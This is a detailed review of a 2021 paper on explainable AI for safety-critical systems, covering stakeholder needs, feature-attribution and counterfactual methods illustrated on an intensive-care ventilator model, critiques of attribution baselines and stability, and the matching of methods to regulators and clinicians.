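# McDermid, Jia, Porter and Habli on AI explainability: the 2021 paper on its technical and ethical dimensions

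## Who needs an explanation of an AI system, and why

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. These models are programs that get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and many are too complex for anyone to read. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods (XAI methods), which give a readable account of a model or of one of its outputs. Much of the literature is about these methods. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) first ask who needs an explanation and what they would do with it, and then which methods might help.

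McDermid, Jia, Porter and Habli all worked at the University of York. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) includes short biographies of all four. John McDermid has been professor of software engineering at York since 1987. Ibrahim Habli works on safety-critical systems and digital health, and Yan Jia on safety management in health care. Zoe Porter has a doctorate in philosophy and studies the ethics and governance of autonomous systems. Porter and McDermid wrote the analysis of who needs explanations and why. Jia analysed the explanation methods and built the worked example, and Habli contributed the safety assurance perspective.

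*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the paper online in August 2021 and then, in October, as one of 16 contributions to a theme issue on "symbiotic autonomous systems". IEEE SMC's *Towards symbiotic autonomous systems* (2023) describes these as systems that can learn and adapt, have varying degrees of autonomy, and interact with their surroundings, each other and humans. The journal labels the paper a review. It contains one illustrative example, on intensive-care data, and no experiment on whether explanations help people. Its claims about people's needs rest on argument and professional experience.

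### The assurance problem

The paper is about critical systems, meaning those that directly affect human well-being, life or liberty. These include purely digital systems, such as software that informs medical treatment or prison sentences, and physical ones, such as highly automated cars and drones.

Engineers have an established way of building critical software. They write requirements, design the system, code it, and test the parts as they put them together. At each stage they define and refine the key safety requirements and verify that the system meets them. This process gives them assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system behaves as intended, including safely. In regulated industries, standards specify what developers must do to obtain this assurance.

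Machine learning does not follow this sequence. Developers train a model on data, measure its performance (for example, how often it flags a tumour in a healthy X-ray), adjust it, and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. Nobody fully specifies the task at the outset. A model is useful because it handles cases outside its training data, such as a pedestrian in an unfamiliar situation, but this also means a reviewer cannot check every case in advance.

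Inspecting the model doesn't help the reviewer either. Most models are too complex to understand this way, and McDermid and colleagues add that a model may not rely on the features a human would use. Some image classifiers, for example, classify an image differently when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. So even a model that an engineer could inspect might be hard to interpret.

The process also involves human choices that are not obvious. The developer of an automated car may accept many false positives, such as the car mistaking a life-size picture on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, so that it misses fewer real pedestrians. Explanation methods can highlight the consequences of that trade-off, but the developer is still accountable for it.

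The authors wrote in 2021 that existing standards gave no basis for assuring such systems, which is now partly out of date. In their 2024 article, McDermid and colleagues cited newer standards for autonomous products and York's guidance on machine-learning components, which engineers had applied to satellite wildfire detection and emergency braking. McDermid and colleagues also conceded that their guidance is not precise about how much evidence is enough.

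### What there is to explain, and when

Someone who asks for an explanation may be asking about the data, the model or a prediction. McDermid and colleagues use "prediction" for any output, including a car's decision to stop at a red light. They adapted their picture of the development process from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), which divides it into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Technical researchers mostly explain models and predictions, but McDermid and colleagues insist that the data should be explained too. They say the people who chose a training set should be able to show that it is balanced by gender or race, or that it covers every sort of road junction in the country where a car will drive.

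Explanations also differ in scope and timing. A local explanation covers one prediction made from one input, such as why a lender's model turned down a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as which facts about applicants generally affect its predictions. A person may want an explanation before a prediction, at the same time, or afterwards. Before the system has run on a case, only global explanations are available, because a local explanation needs a prediction to explain.

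That matters for regulators, who have to decide before deployment. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. None reported deploying a global method, though some had studied them in research settings.

### Eight classes of stakeholder

McDermid and colleagues sort the people who might want an explanation by their relation to the system.

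| Stakeholder | Relation to the system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-recipients | Do not use it, but its predictions affect them directly | Mortgage applicants, hospital patients, offenders in custody |
| End users | Use it, and its predictions affect them directly | Car drivers, online shoppers |
| Expert users | Use it to decide about someone else, and may be accountable for the result | Clinicians, remote pilots |
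| Regulators | Neither use it nor live with its predictions; approve it and oversee its continued use | Medical and vehicle-safety agencies |
| Service providers | Put it forward for approval and vouch for it; may be legally liable | Manufacturers, software companies |
| Accident and incident investigators | Analyse what went wrong and recommend changes | The US National Transportation Safety Board |
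| Lawyers and courts | Determine who is liable for harm | Barristers, prosecutors |
| Insurers | Cover the financial risk, and may demand stricter standards than the regulator | Motor insurers |

A patient (a prediction-recipient) and a clinician (an expert user) have an interest in the same prediction, but only the clinician has the system in front of them, so whatever the patient learns will usually come through the clinician. End users can also lack information about predictions, even when they use the system directly. A person in an automated car, for example, may never see it classify a cyclist.

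The authors deliberately gave developers no class of their own, because they wanted to concentrate on people outside the development team. A service provider may also be the developer, however. Evidence from the time supports their choice. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations were usually used by machine-learning engineers to debug models. For *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues then brought together 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers for a day, and reported that explanation methods were not yet providing transparency for outsiders. Both studies drew on the network of one organisation, the Partnership on AI, so they are better evidence that outsiders were poorly served than of how poorly.

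The York scheme also has no place for people whose only connection to a system is that their personal data helped to train it, and this omission is harder to defend than the first. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier scheme of theirs with six roles, including a "data subject" role for anyone whose personal data was used in training. Someone whose hospital records helped to train a model has an obvious interest in how it works, even if they never receive a prediction from it.

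### Six purposes

Clarity comes first in the paper because the other five purposes depend on it. Almost by definition, all stakeholders want it, and it calls for every combination the paper considers: global explanations before deployment, and local ones during and after a prediction. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, gives the example of an image classifier that may reliably tell wolves from huskies on its test images while relying on the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow would alert the developer that the model is unlikely to work on other photographs. McDermid and colleagues add that providers should be honest when a clear explanation is not feasible.

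Compliance means showing that a system meets the law, regulation or best practice. A regulator or compliance officer needs global explanations before deployment. An individual with a legal right to know the logic behind an output needs a local explanation afterwards, and local explanations at the time of each prediction might help to monitor a system in service. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed data scientists, who said that financial organisations must audit every deployed model internally, and that auditors would like to change the inputs slightly and watch the output. An unexpectedly large change in the output suggests that the model is unstable.

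A clinician deciding whether to act on a recommendation wants confidence in that one prediction, and so needs a local explanation at the same time as the prediction. Global explanations help earlier, when somebody is deciding how far to trust the model's whole range of predictions. McDermid and colleagues cite research suggesting that sufficiently detailed explanations affect whether users accept algorithmic decisions. Acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation has informed anyone, though. Weller recounts a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. Their requests succeeded 60% of the time with no reason given, 94% with a real reason ("I'm in a rush") and 93% with the empty reason that they had to make copies. An explanation with no content may therefore persuade people almost as well as a true one. McDermid and colleagues do warn that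 explanations which look more rigorous than they are lead to unjustified trust, but their list of purposes, unlike Weller's, leaves out the provider who simply wants customers to feel comfortable.

Consent and control concern people's ability to run their own affairs. The authors' example of consent is a person weighing a recommendation from a digital assistant. Their example of control is a driver whose automated car asks them to take back the wheel, and who must understand the request well enough to do so effectively. Both need local explanations at the same time as the prediction. The authors later doubt whether such explanations would be useful to drivers in practice, so the driving case looks rather weak.

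To support a *challenge* to a prediction, McDermid and colleagues recommend a local explanation after the event. Their example is COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and which often wrongly gave high risk scores to black defendants and low ones to white defendants. The example fits this recommendation poorly, because a local explanation covers one defendant's score, while the complaint is about a pattern across many people. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a lawyer looking for systematic bias may want global explanations too.

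Continual improvement needs both local and global explanations. Developers, investigators and regulators use them to find and correct faults. At the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues ran, one participant described language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris. The participant's organisation had no procedure for data scientists to expose and change such links. A local explanation could reveal one instance of the confusion, and a global one could indicate how widespread it is.

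McDermid and colleagues call these purposes "broadly ethical in nature", meaning that they concern what people and organisations owe one another, whether a model's predictions meet reasonable expectations of fairness and respect, and whether individuals keep their autonomy. This is most convincing for consent and challenge, where someone has a claim on someone else. An engineer debugging a model that confuses the two Hiltons may not owe anyone anything. In a critical system, however, an uncorrected fault can injure a patient or a pedestrian, so even routine debugging becomes part of a duty of care. McDermid and colleagues also hold that explanation methods can serve these purposes only in part, because describing what a model did does not justify it.

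### Where the list comes from

The authors drew the six purposes from their considerable experience working with developers, industry and regulators. The University of York's *Project team* page records that McDermid has advised NASA and Rolls-Royce, has been an expert witness in cases about complex systems, and sits on the board of the Health and Safety Executive, which the paper lists among investigators. Habli has worked with Britain's National Health Service on assuring digital interventions. But readers cannot check this experience as they could check data, and it probably includes more time with regulators than with mortgage applicants. The authors call their analysis indicative, not definitive or exhaustive, and ask for empirical study of which stakeholders want explanations and for which reasons.

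Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, also started from what stakeholders want, but drew this from the literature. They identified 29 "desiderata", such as trust, fairness and usability, in more than 100 publications and assigned them to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests, because most of them only asserted that explanations would help. Where a publication named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues chose one using what they describe as mostly common sense. Informed consent, which makes up half of one of York's six purposes, appeared in only three of the publications.

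Langer and colleagues describe how an explanation becomes useful, which the York paper does not. A method supplies information that changes a person's understanding, and this change affects whether the person gets what they wanted. Context influences both of the last two steps. They also distinguish knowing whether a system is fair from the system being fair. An explanation can show a regulator that a system is unfair without making it any fairer.

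McDermid and colleagues mostly add considerations from outside the system. Langer and colleagues list safety as one of 29 desiderata, whereas McDermid and colleagues treat safety and assurance as the reason for seeking explanations. They also consider timing as a separate question, distinguish expert users from end users, and include investigators, courts and insurers as separate groups. Their claim to have added prediction-recipients to the classes in Arrieta and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of about 400 contributions, needs some qualification. According to Langer and colleagues, the survey already had a class for users affected by a model's decisions. McDermid and colleagues refined this by recognising that many of the people affected are not users.

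Some of the empirical work that McDermid and his co-authors asked for has since appeared. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with early adopters who build systems from several cooperating language models. Those in compliance-heavy work wanted transparency for auditing, and several others wanted it to build trust. These aims match York's purposes of compliance and confidence fairly well. Some wanted transparency so that other people could reproduce their systems, which is not among York's six purposes. All the interviewees were builders, so the study doesn't show what patients, courts and insurers want.

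## How the explanation methods work, shown on a ventilator model

McDermid and colleagues illustrate their survey of explanation methods with a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. A ventilator pumps air through a tube into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe unaided. Clinicians who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but the risk of pneumonia and other complications grows the longer it stays in.

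Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the model in more detail. Jia and Habli worked on both papers. The data come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of records from a Boston hospital. The team started with 8,860 ventilated admissions and excluded all but 2,299, mainly because many records lacked at least one of the 25 features the model needs. They used 1,839 admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing. The features include age, gender, ethnicity, heart rate, blood pressure and the ventilator's settings. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for *staying* on the ventilator, and a score above 0.5 means it predicts that the patient will stay on it.

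### Scoring the inputs

Some models need no separate explanation method. A linear regression has one weight per feature, and if the features are on similar scales, the weights serve as rough importance scores. A neural network has too many weights to interpret this way, so its users need a post-hoc explanation. Feature importance is the most popular kind.

*Permutation importance* is a global method. An engineer measures the model's performance on a dataset, shuffles one feature so that each patient gets some other patient's value, and measures again:

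$$I_j = s(f, X) - s(f, X^{(j)})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the data, $X^{(j)}$ is the data with feature $j$ shuffled, and $s$ is a performance measure such as accuracy. If shuffling heart rate cut accuracy from 86% to 80%, heart rate would have an importance of six percentage points. The method works on any model, but it does not explain the model's prediction for an individual patient.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) does. It makes many altered copies $z$ of one patient's record, runs the complex model on all of them, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

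$$\min_g \; \sum_z w(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2 + \text{complexity}(g)$$

The weight $w(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the real patient. If $g$ is a linear model, its coefficients are the explanation. The method assumes that some simple model behaves like the complex one for copies close to the real patient.

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In this setting the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The score for feature $j$ is

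$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $p$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when $j$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

A model with two features, A and B, might output 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the output by 0.3 and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so A's score is the average, 0.45. For B the increases are 0.1 and 0.4, so its score is 0.25. The scores sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. The features' separate effects account for 0.4 of this. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it evenly between them.

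With 25 features there are more than 33 million subsets to try. *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a set of tools for approximating Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a weighted linear regression and works on any model, and TreeSHAP is a faster version for models built from decision trees. The formula doesn't specify what "without a feature" means, and a network needs a value for every input, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from the training data.

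Methods that alter inputs and rerun the model can be slow. Gradient-based methods instead use the slope of the output with respect to each input, $\partial f/\partial x_j$, which a program can get for all the inputs at once. *Gradient × Input* multiplies that slope by the input's value. Slopes can mislead, though. Suppose the output is twice the input until it reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For an input of 1 the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output isn't zero. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

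$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

From a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope and the score are both 1. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, uses 50 steps.

*DeepLIFT* (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method the York team used, reaches a similar result with a single backward pass through the network. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. Jia and colleagues give the score as $(x_j - x'_j)$ times a modified gradient. Where a neuron's response is non-linear, the modified gradient is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT a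 good approximation to Integrated Gradients in most situations, and they produced their results in a minute or two on a modest computer.

### Two networks with almost the same accuracy

McDermid and colleagues used the ventilator data to train a convolutional network (CNN), a type best known from image analysis, and another deep neural network (DNN). The two performed about equally well on two measures. The CNN was right 86.5% of the time and the DNN 87.1%, and both had an area under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

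DeepLIFT did find differences between the two networks. Ethnicity, gender and age all had near-zero importance in the CNN, while age and gender had more in the DNN. Both networks relied heavily on the Richmond scale, which records how alert or sedated a patient is. The CNN gave more importance than the DNN to tidal volume (the depth of each breath) and to the ventilator's mode, which a clinician would normally consider.

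McDermid and colleagues infer that the CNN is more consistent with clinical knowledge, and that performance figures alone are not enough to judge whether a model is suitable for giving advice in a safety-critical setting. They say regulators deciding which model to approve should see such differences. But they warn that it would be "over-simplistic" to conclude that the CNN is less biased. Preventing a model from using a protected characteristic directly rarely removes the risk of bias, and can even increase it. One reason is that other features carry some of the same information. For example, weight on admission, one of the 25 features, differs on average between men and women.

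### One patient's counterfactual

Example-based methods explain a prediction by means of other cases. A counterfactual explanation is the solution to a search problem: given a patient $x$, find

$$\min_c \; d(x, c) \quad \text{such that } f(c) \text{ is the desired prediction}$$

The distance $d$ might count the features that differ, or add up the sizes of the differences. McDermid and colleagues list two related tools, which they consider more useful for helping developers during training than for explaining a model directly. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong prediction. Influential instances are the training cases that most affected what the model learned.

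Jia and colleagues show a counterfactual for a 78-year-old woman admitted as an emergency, whose score for staying on the ventilator was 0.93. The program they used, DiCE, changed nine of her 25 features.

| Feature | Patient | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 119 | 110 |
| Oxygen in the air supplied | 100% | 40% |
| Pressure kept in the lungs between breaths (PEEP) | 10 | 5 |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 | 10 |
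| Spontaneous breaths per minute | 0 | 24 |
| Richmond scale | −1 (drowsy) | 0 (alert and calm) |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 124 | 118 |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Successfully completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | SIMV/PSV |
| **Model output** | **0.93** | **0.17** |

The set of changes is larger than necessary. When Jia and colleagues put arterial oxygen back to 124, the output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169, so the other eight changes were enough. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same model, gives two more counterfactuals for this patient, each with only five changes and with outputs of 0.44 and 0.36. Jia and colleagues call five the minimum, but finding a set of five doesn't rule out a smaller one. All three counterfactuals include a lower PEEP,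 a successful breathing trial and a new ventilator mode.

A clinician can't make every change on this list. Nobody can set a patient's spontaneous breathing to 24 breaths a minute, and the patient has to pass the breathing trial. A clinician can turn the oxygen supply down from 100% to 40%, and the model would then probably give a lower score, whether or not the patient could cope. In the training data, low oxygen settings probably go with readiness because clinicians turn the oxygen down as patients recover. The counterfactual therefore shows what would change the model's output, which may differ from what would make the patient ready.

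McDermid and colleagues are imprecise about this when they write that counterfactuals can indicate which changes in state or treatment a patient needs before leaving hospital. Jia and colleagues are more careful in the later paper, where they say that the model does not directly recommend a course of action and that clinicians should use the examples as relevant information when they make their own plan.

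### What a score near zero means

In their detailed paper on the ventilator model, Jia and colleagues make a stronger claim about bias than the 2021 review does. They conclude from the scores near zero for ethnicity, gender and age that the CNN "does not rely on sensitive attributes that can inadvertently lead to bias". These scores show that the model is unbiased only if a score near zero means that the model ignores the feature and ignoring the feature prevents bias. McDermid and colleagues reject the second assumption. The first is doubtful too, because of how the York team calculated the scores.

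Jia and colleagues used the minimum value of every feature in the dataset as the reference input. They had rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, so the reference was a row of zeros, and each score was the patient's rescaled value times the modified gradient. A feature at its minimum therefore scores zero, however the network uses it. They noticed this for the 78-year-old patient, whose spontaneous breathing rate was 0 and so scored 0, and commented that the feature might matter in other cases. But it is one of the nine features that DiCE changed to reverse her prediction.

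Neither paper applies the point to gender, but the formula gives everyone whose gender is coded 0 a gender score of zero, because rescaling turns any feature with two values into 0 and 1. If the ethnicity codes are numbers, the group with the lowest code also gets an ethnicity score of zero.

A second problem is that averaging can hide a feature's effect. The later paper describes the overall scores as averages across the whole dataset, and the published charts have bars on both sides of zero, so the scores seem to be averaged with their signs, which lets positive and negative values cancel out. For example, a network might raise the output by 0.2 for sedated men and lower it by 0.2 for alert men. If the data held equal numbers of each, and women were coded as 0, the average score for gender could be zero even though gender affected every man's prediction. Averaging the absolute values of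 the scores would avoid this.

So a bar near zero is weak evidence that the CNN ignores gender or ethnicity, though it may well ignore them. The DNN's higher scores for age and gender are better evidence that it uses those features, since a network that didn't use a feature would be unlikely to produce them. The baseline matters less for age because few patients can be at the minimum, but positive and negative scores can still cancel. A more direct test would be to switch the recorded gender of each patient in the test set, run the model again, and measure how much each output changes.

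The choice of baseline has drawn much criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, calls the all-zero baseline "often pathological" because it conflates a feature's importance to the model with whether its value is non-zero. The line from such a baseline to a real case may also begin far from any training data, where training has not constrained the network's behaviour. Every importance score in York's work, for example, is a comparison with a reference patient who has the lowest heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in the dataset all at once. Such a patient is very unlikely, and the CNN's output for them is 0.13, meaning ready to come off the ventilator.

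One advantage of using the minimum as the baseline is that the sign of a score is easier to interpret than it would be with an average patient. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) argues that the sign should show which way a change in the feature pushes the prediction. No patient can be below the minimum, so a positive score in the York charts means that a higher value of the feature pushed the output towards staying on the ventilator.

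For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* (2025) recommends a baseline close to a true counterfactual, which is roughly the same patient without the disease. In its tests of Integrated Gradients, the scores became less accurate as the baseline moved from the counterfactual towards all zeros. DiCE had already produced counterfactuals for the ventilator model, so the York team could have tried a similar baseline.

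### How far to trust feature importance

A better baseline would not remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When the features don't interact, these methods also give each one the score it would get on its own. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can use these scores to do reliably better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

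The proof relies on the scores depending partly on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the patient. For any behaviour near the patient, such as an output that rises with age, and any score for age, there is a model that has both. The same score is therefore compatible with an output that rises with age, falls with it or does not respond to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. The York conclusion about sensitive attributes relies on the same kind of inference.

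Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their theorem about all possible models matters for the ones people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular. For a sample of cases, they used the explanation methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the answers by changing the feature and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. A baseline of minimum values, like York's, generally did better than a baseline of average values, but both were often near chance.

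These results are a reason for caution about the ventilator scores, but they don't refute them. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, although its scores are also additive and usually close to those of Integrated Gradients. The theorem also assumes features with many possible values, so it fits age better than gender. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features and detect over 90% of the cases where it is.

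The most relevant recent result is in *The Attribution Impossibility*, where Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a limit on ranking features by importance. If retraining a model can reverse the scores of two features, no ranking can match the scores in the model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. Such reversals are typically possible when the two features are strongly correlated. For example, if one trained model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income, any fixed order is wrong about one of the models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

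Rankings were unstable in this way for 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. When two correlated features have equal effects, either order is equally likely. The order becomes more stable as the difference between the effects grows. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, the order reversed about half the time when the effects were equal, but it never reversed when they differed by 0.2.

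This matters when comparing the CNN and the DNN, because McDermid and colleagues give one set of scores for each. Several of the 25 features overlap heavily, including three measures of blood pressure and four of pressure in the airway. Even two CNNs with different random starting points might be equally accurate but rank these features differently, so some of the apparent difference between the network types could be due to chance. Age and gender have no such near-duplicates, so the theorem gives less reason to doubt the comparison for those two features.

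Instability matters less to a regulator approving one trained network, since the scores still describe that network. It matters more once the provider retrains the model, or if anyone takes the scores as facts about CNNs or patients. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where two features can't be told apart. This brought reversals below 1% in their tests. To apply it to the ventilator example, the York team would have to train each type of network at least 25 times.

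## How the paper matches methods to people

McDermid and colleagues match stakeholders to explanation methods in one table, offered as a starting point for people who have to choose a method or require one. A reader starts with a stakeholder and a task, such as a regulator approving a system, and looks up that person's purposes and when they need the explanation. These determine what needs explaining (the data, the model or a prediction) and whether the explanation should be global or local. The reader then finds a short list of candidate methods. The version below turns the paper's six columns into rows.

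| Stakeholder and task | Purposes | When | Data | Model (global) | Prediction (local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances | – |
| Investigator studying an accident or incident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Local, global | Permutation importance, counterfactuals, TreeSHAP | KernelSHAP, counterfactuals |
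| Service provider deploying a system | Confidence, compliance, possibly continual improvement | Before deployment | Global | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances | – |
| End user of a service | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | – | – | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |
| Expert user making a decision | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Local, global | Permutation importance, interpretable models | Interpretable models, counterfactuals |
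| Prediction-recipient affected by a decision | Challenge | With the decision | Local | – | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether hospitals may use the ventilator model. Before deployment, the regulator wants confidence in the model and evidence that it complies with the rules. There are no predictions about real patients yet, so the last column is empty. The provider should explain the dataset as a whole, perhaps by showing that the admissions in it resemble the patients these hospitals treat. Three methods could explain the model. If it is a logistic regression, the regulator can read its weights. Adversarial examples show how small a change in a patient's record can produce a wrong prediction, and influential instances show which training patients the model depends on most.

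When a model gives a ventilated patient a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, the clinician has to decide whether to act on the prediction. The clinician wants to know how much confidence it deserves, to keep control of the decision, and perhaps to challenge the model. Permutation importance can show in advance which inputs the model generally relies on. For this patient, the clinician needs a local explanation at the time of the decision, either from an interpretable model or from a counterfactual. McDermid and colleagues expect counterfactuals to be particularly useful when the clinician has information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result, and disagrees with the prediction. The counterfactual shows which inputs would have to differ for the prediction to match the clinician's view.

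### Where the table contradicts the paper

The regulator's row is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It includes adversarial examples and influential instances, which McDermid and colleagues otherwise treat as training tools. They also describe example-based methods as normally local, but the table lists these two as global. The row is partly defensible, because an engineer can measure which training cases most affected the model overall, and a regulator may well want evidence that small changes to the input don't disrupt the model's output.

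It is odder that the row has no feature-importance method, because the ventilator example was supposed to show that regulators should see the differences DeepLIFT found between two equally accurate networks. The authors also say that the example reflects the needs of an expert user, but the table lists DeepLIFT only for end users and prediction-recipients, who are probably the least able to interpret it.

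The paper is also inconsistent about when a challenge happens. Its list of purposes puts the explanation after the prediction, and the table puts it at the moment of decision. The discussion allows for both an immediate objection and a later legal one. A loan applicant might object on the spot, but a sedated patient on a ventilator can't, nor can most people who learn of a decision by letter.

The table omits insurers, one of the paper's eight classes of stakeholder, and includes lawyers and courts only in a footnote to the investigator's column.

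McDermid and colleagues say that the table is illustrative and does not give a unique answer. For example, either LIME or DeepLIFT could explain a prediction to someone investigating an accident that involved a deep network. They doubt that anyone will codify the choice of method soon, if it is possible at all. This fairly answers the complaint about insurers, but it doesn't help a regulator who follows the table and asks for two developer tools but not for the feature scores that McDermid and colleagues recommend. The choice between methods can also matter more than their example suggests, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME sometimes did much better than Integrated Gradients, a close relative of DeepLIFT, on the same tabular data.

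### Sorting the methods by phase

Jia and colleagues, including McDermid and Habli, sort the methods by phase of development in their later paper on the safety of the ventilator model. Prototypes, which are typical cases that summarise a large dataset, help developers, regulators and hospital managers understand the data. Only developers use adversarial examples and influential instances, and they do so during training. When the team validates the trained model, developers, regulators, hospital managers and insurers look at global feature importance and counterfactuals. Clinicians and patients get local feature importance and counterfactuals once the system is in use.

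This arrangement removes the worst contradictions. It matches regulators with feature importance and includes insurers, and Jia and colleagues now class adversarial examples and influential instances as local. But they drop the list of purposes and refer readers to the 2021 paper for accident investigation, so the newer scheme doesn't replace the older one.

One of their experiments illustrates why influential instances suit developers. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train on patients who had needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours, because clinicians may have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two networks' predictions differed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to come off the ventilator. The team then estimated how much each training case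 had helped or harmed that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube back, and the team decided to leave the whole group out.

The evidence is weak. Such patients made up about a tenth of the otherwise eligible admissions, so any 15 cases might include one or two of them by chance. But this was a decision about what to train on, which is up to the developer.

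### What regulators and clinicians asked for

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has since consulted some of these stakeholders through an expert group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) describe the group's work in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*. The group looked at three models that predict heart attacks from synthetic patient records. Regulators valued global explanations, especially feature rankings, and wanted to compare the rankings of several models before choosing one. They had little interest in explanations of individual cases. Clinicians wanted these local explanations, but found LIME's charts too slow to interpret in a busy clinic. They had similar trouble with counterfactuals, some of which involved changing a patient's age.

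These preferences fit the York table, in which regulators get global explanations and clinicians get local ones. They also support the later paper's use of feature importance for regulators.

The MHRA also held a workshop on explainability in March 2025 as part of the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it tries out AI medical devices with their makers. Its report *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, one of three in *AI Airlock simulation workshops* (2025), is not official policy. Participants again matched global explanations to regulators and local ones to clinicians, and recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group of users. They thought most patients want a readable account of how a decision came about, without the technical detail. KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT, which the York table lists for patients, produce numerical scores that somebody would have to put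 into words. Participants also pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining.

The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, which uses large language models to extract information from cancer patients' records and match the patients to treatments. Its makers explain it with a written statement for different audiences, a step-by-step account of how it reached each recommendation, and charts. The York table includes similar charts but neither written form.

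### Should critical decisions use only interpretable models?

Interpretable models appear in five of the six rows of the York table. A provider can add SHAP or a counterfactual for one audience, but usually cannot add an interpretable model that way, because the developer chooses one type of model for everyone. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their table therefore seems to support the view that critical decisions should use only interpretable models. They disagree with that view, which they attribute to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

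Jia and colleagues summarise Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) as the claim that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong somewhere. Suppose a simple rule agrees with a network on 90% of patients. A clinician who relies on the rule to understand the network can't tell whether today's patient is one of the other 10%.

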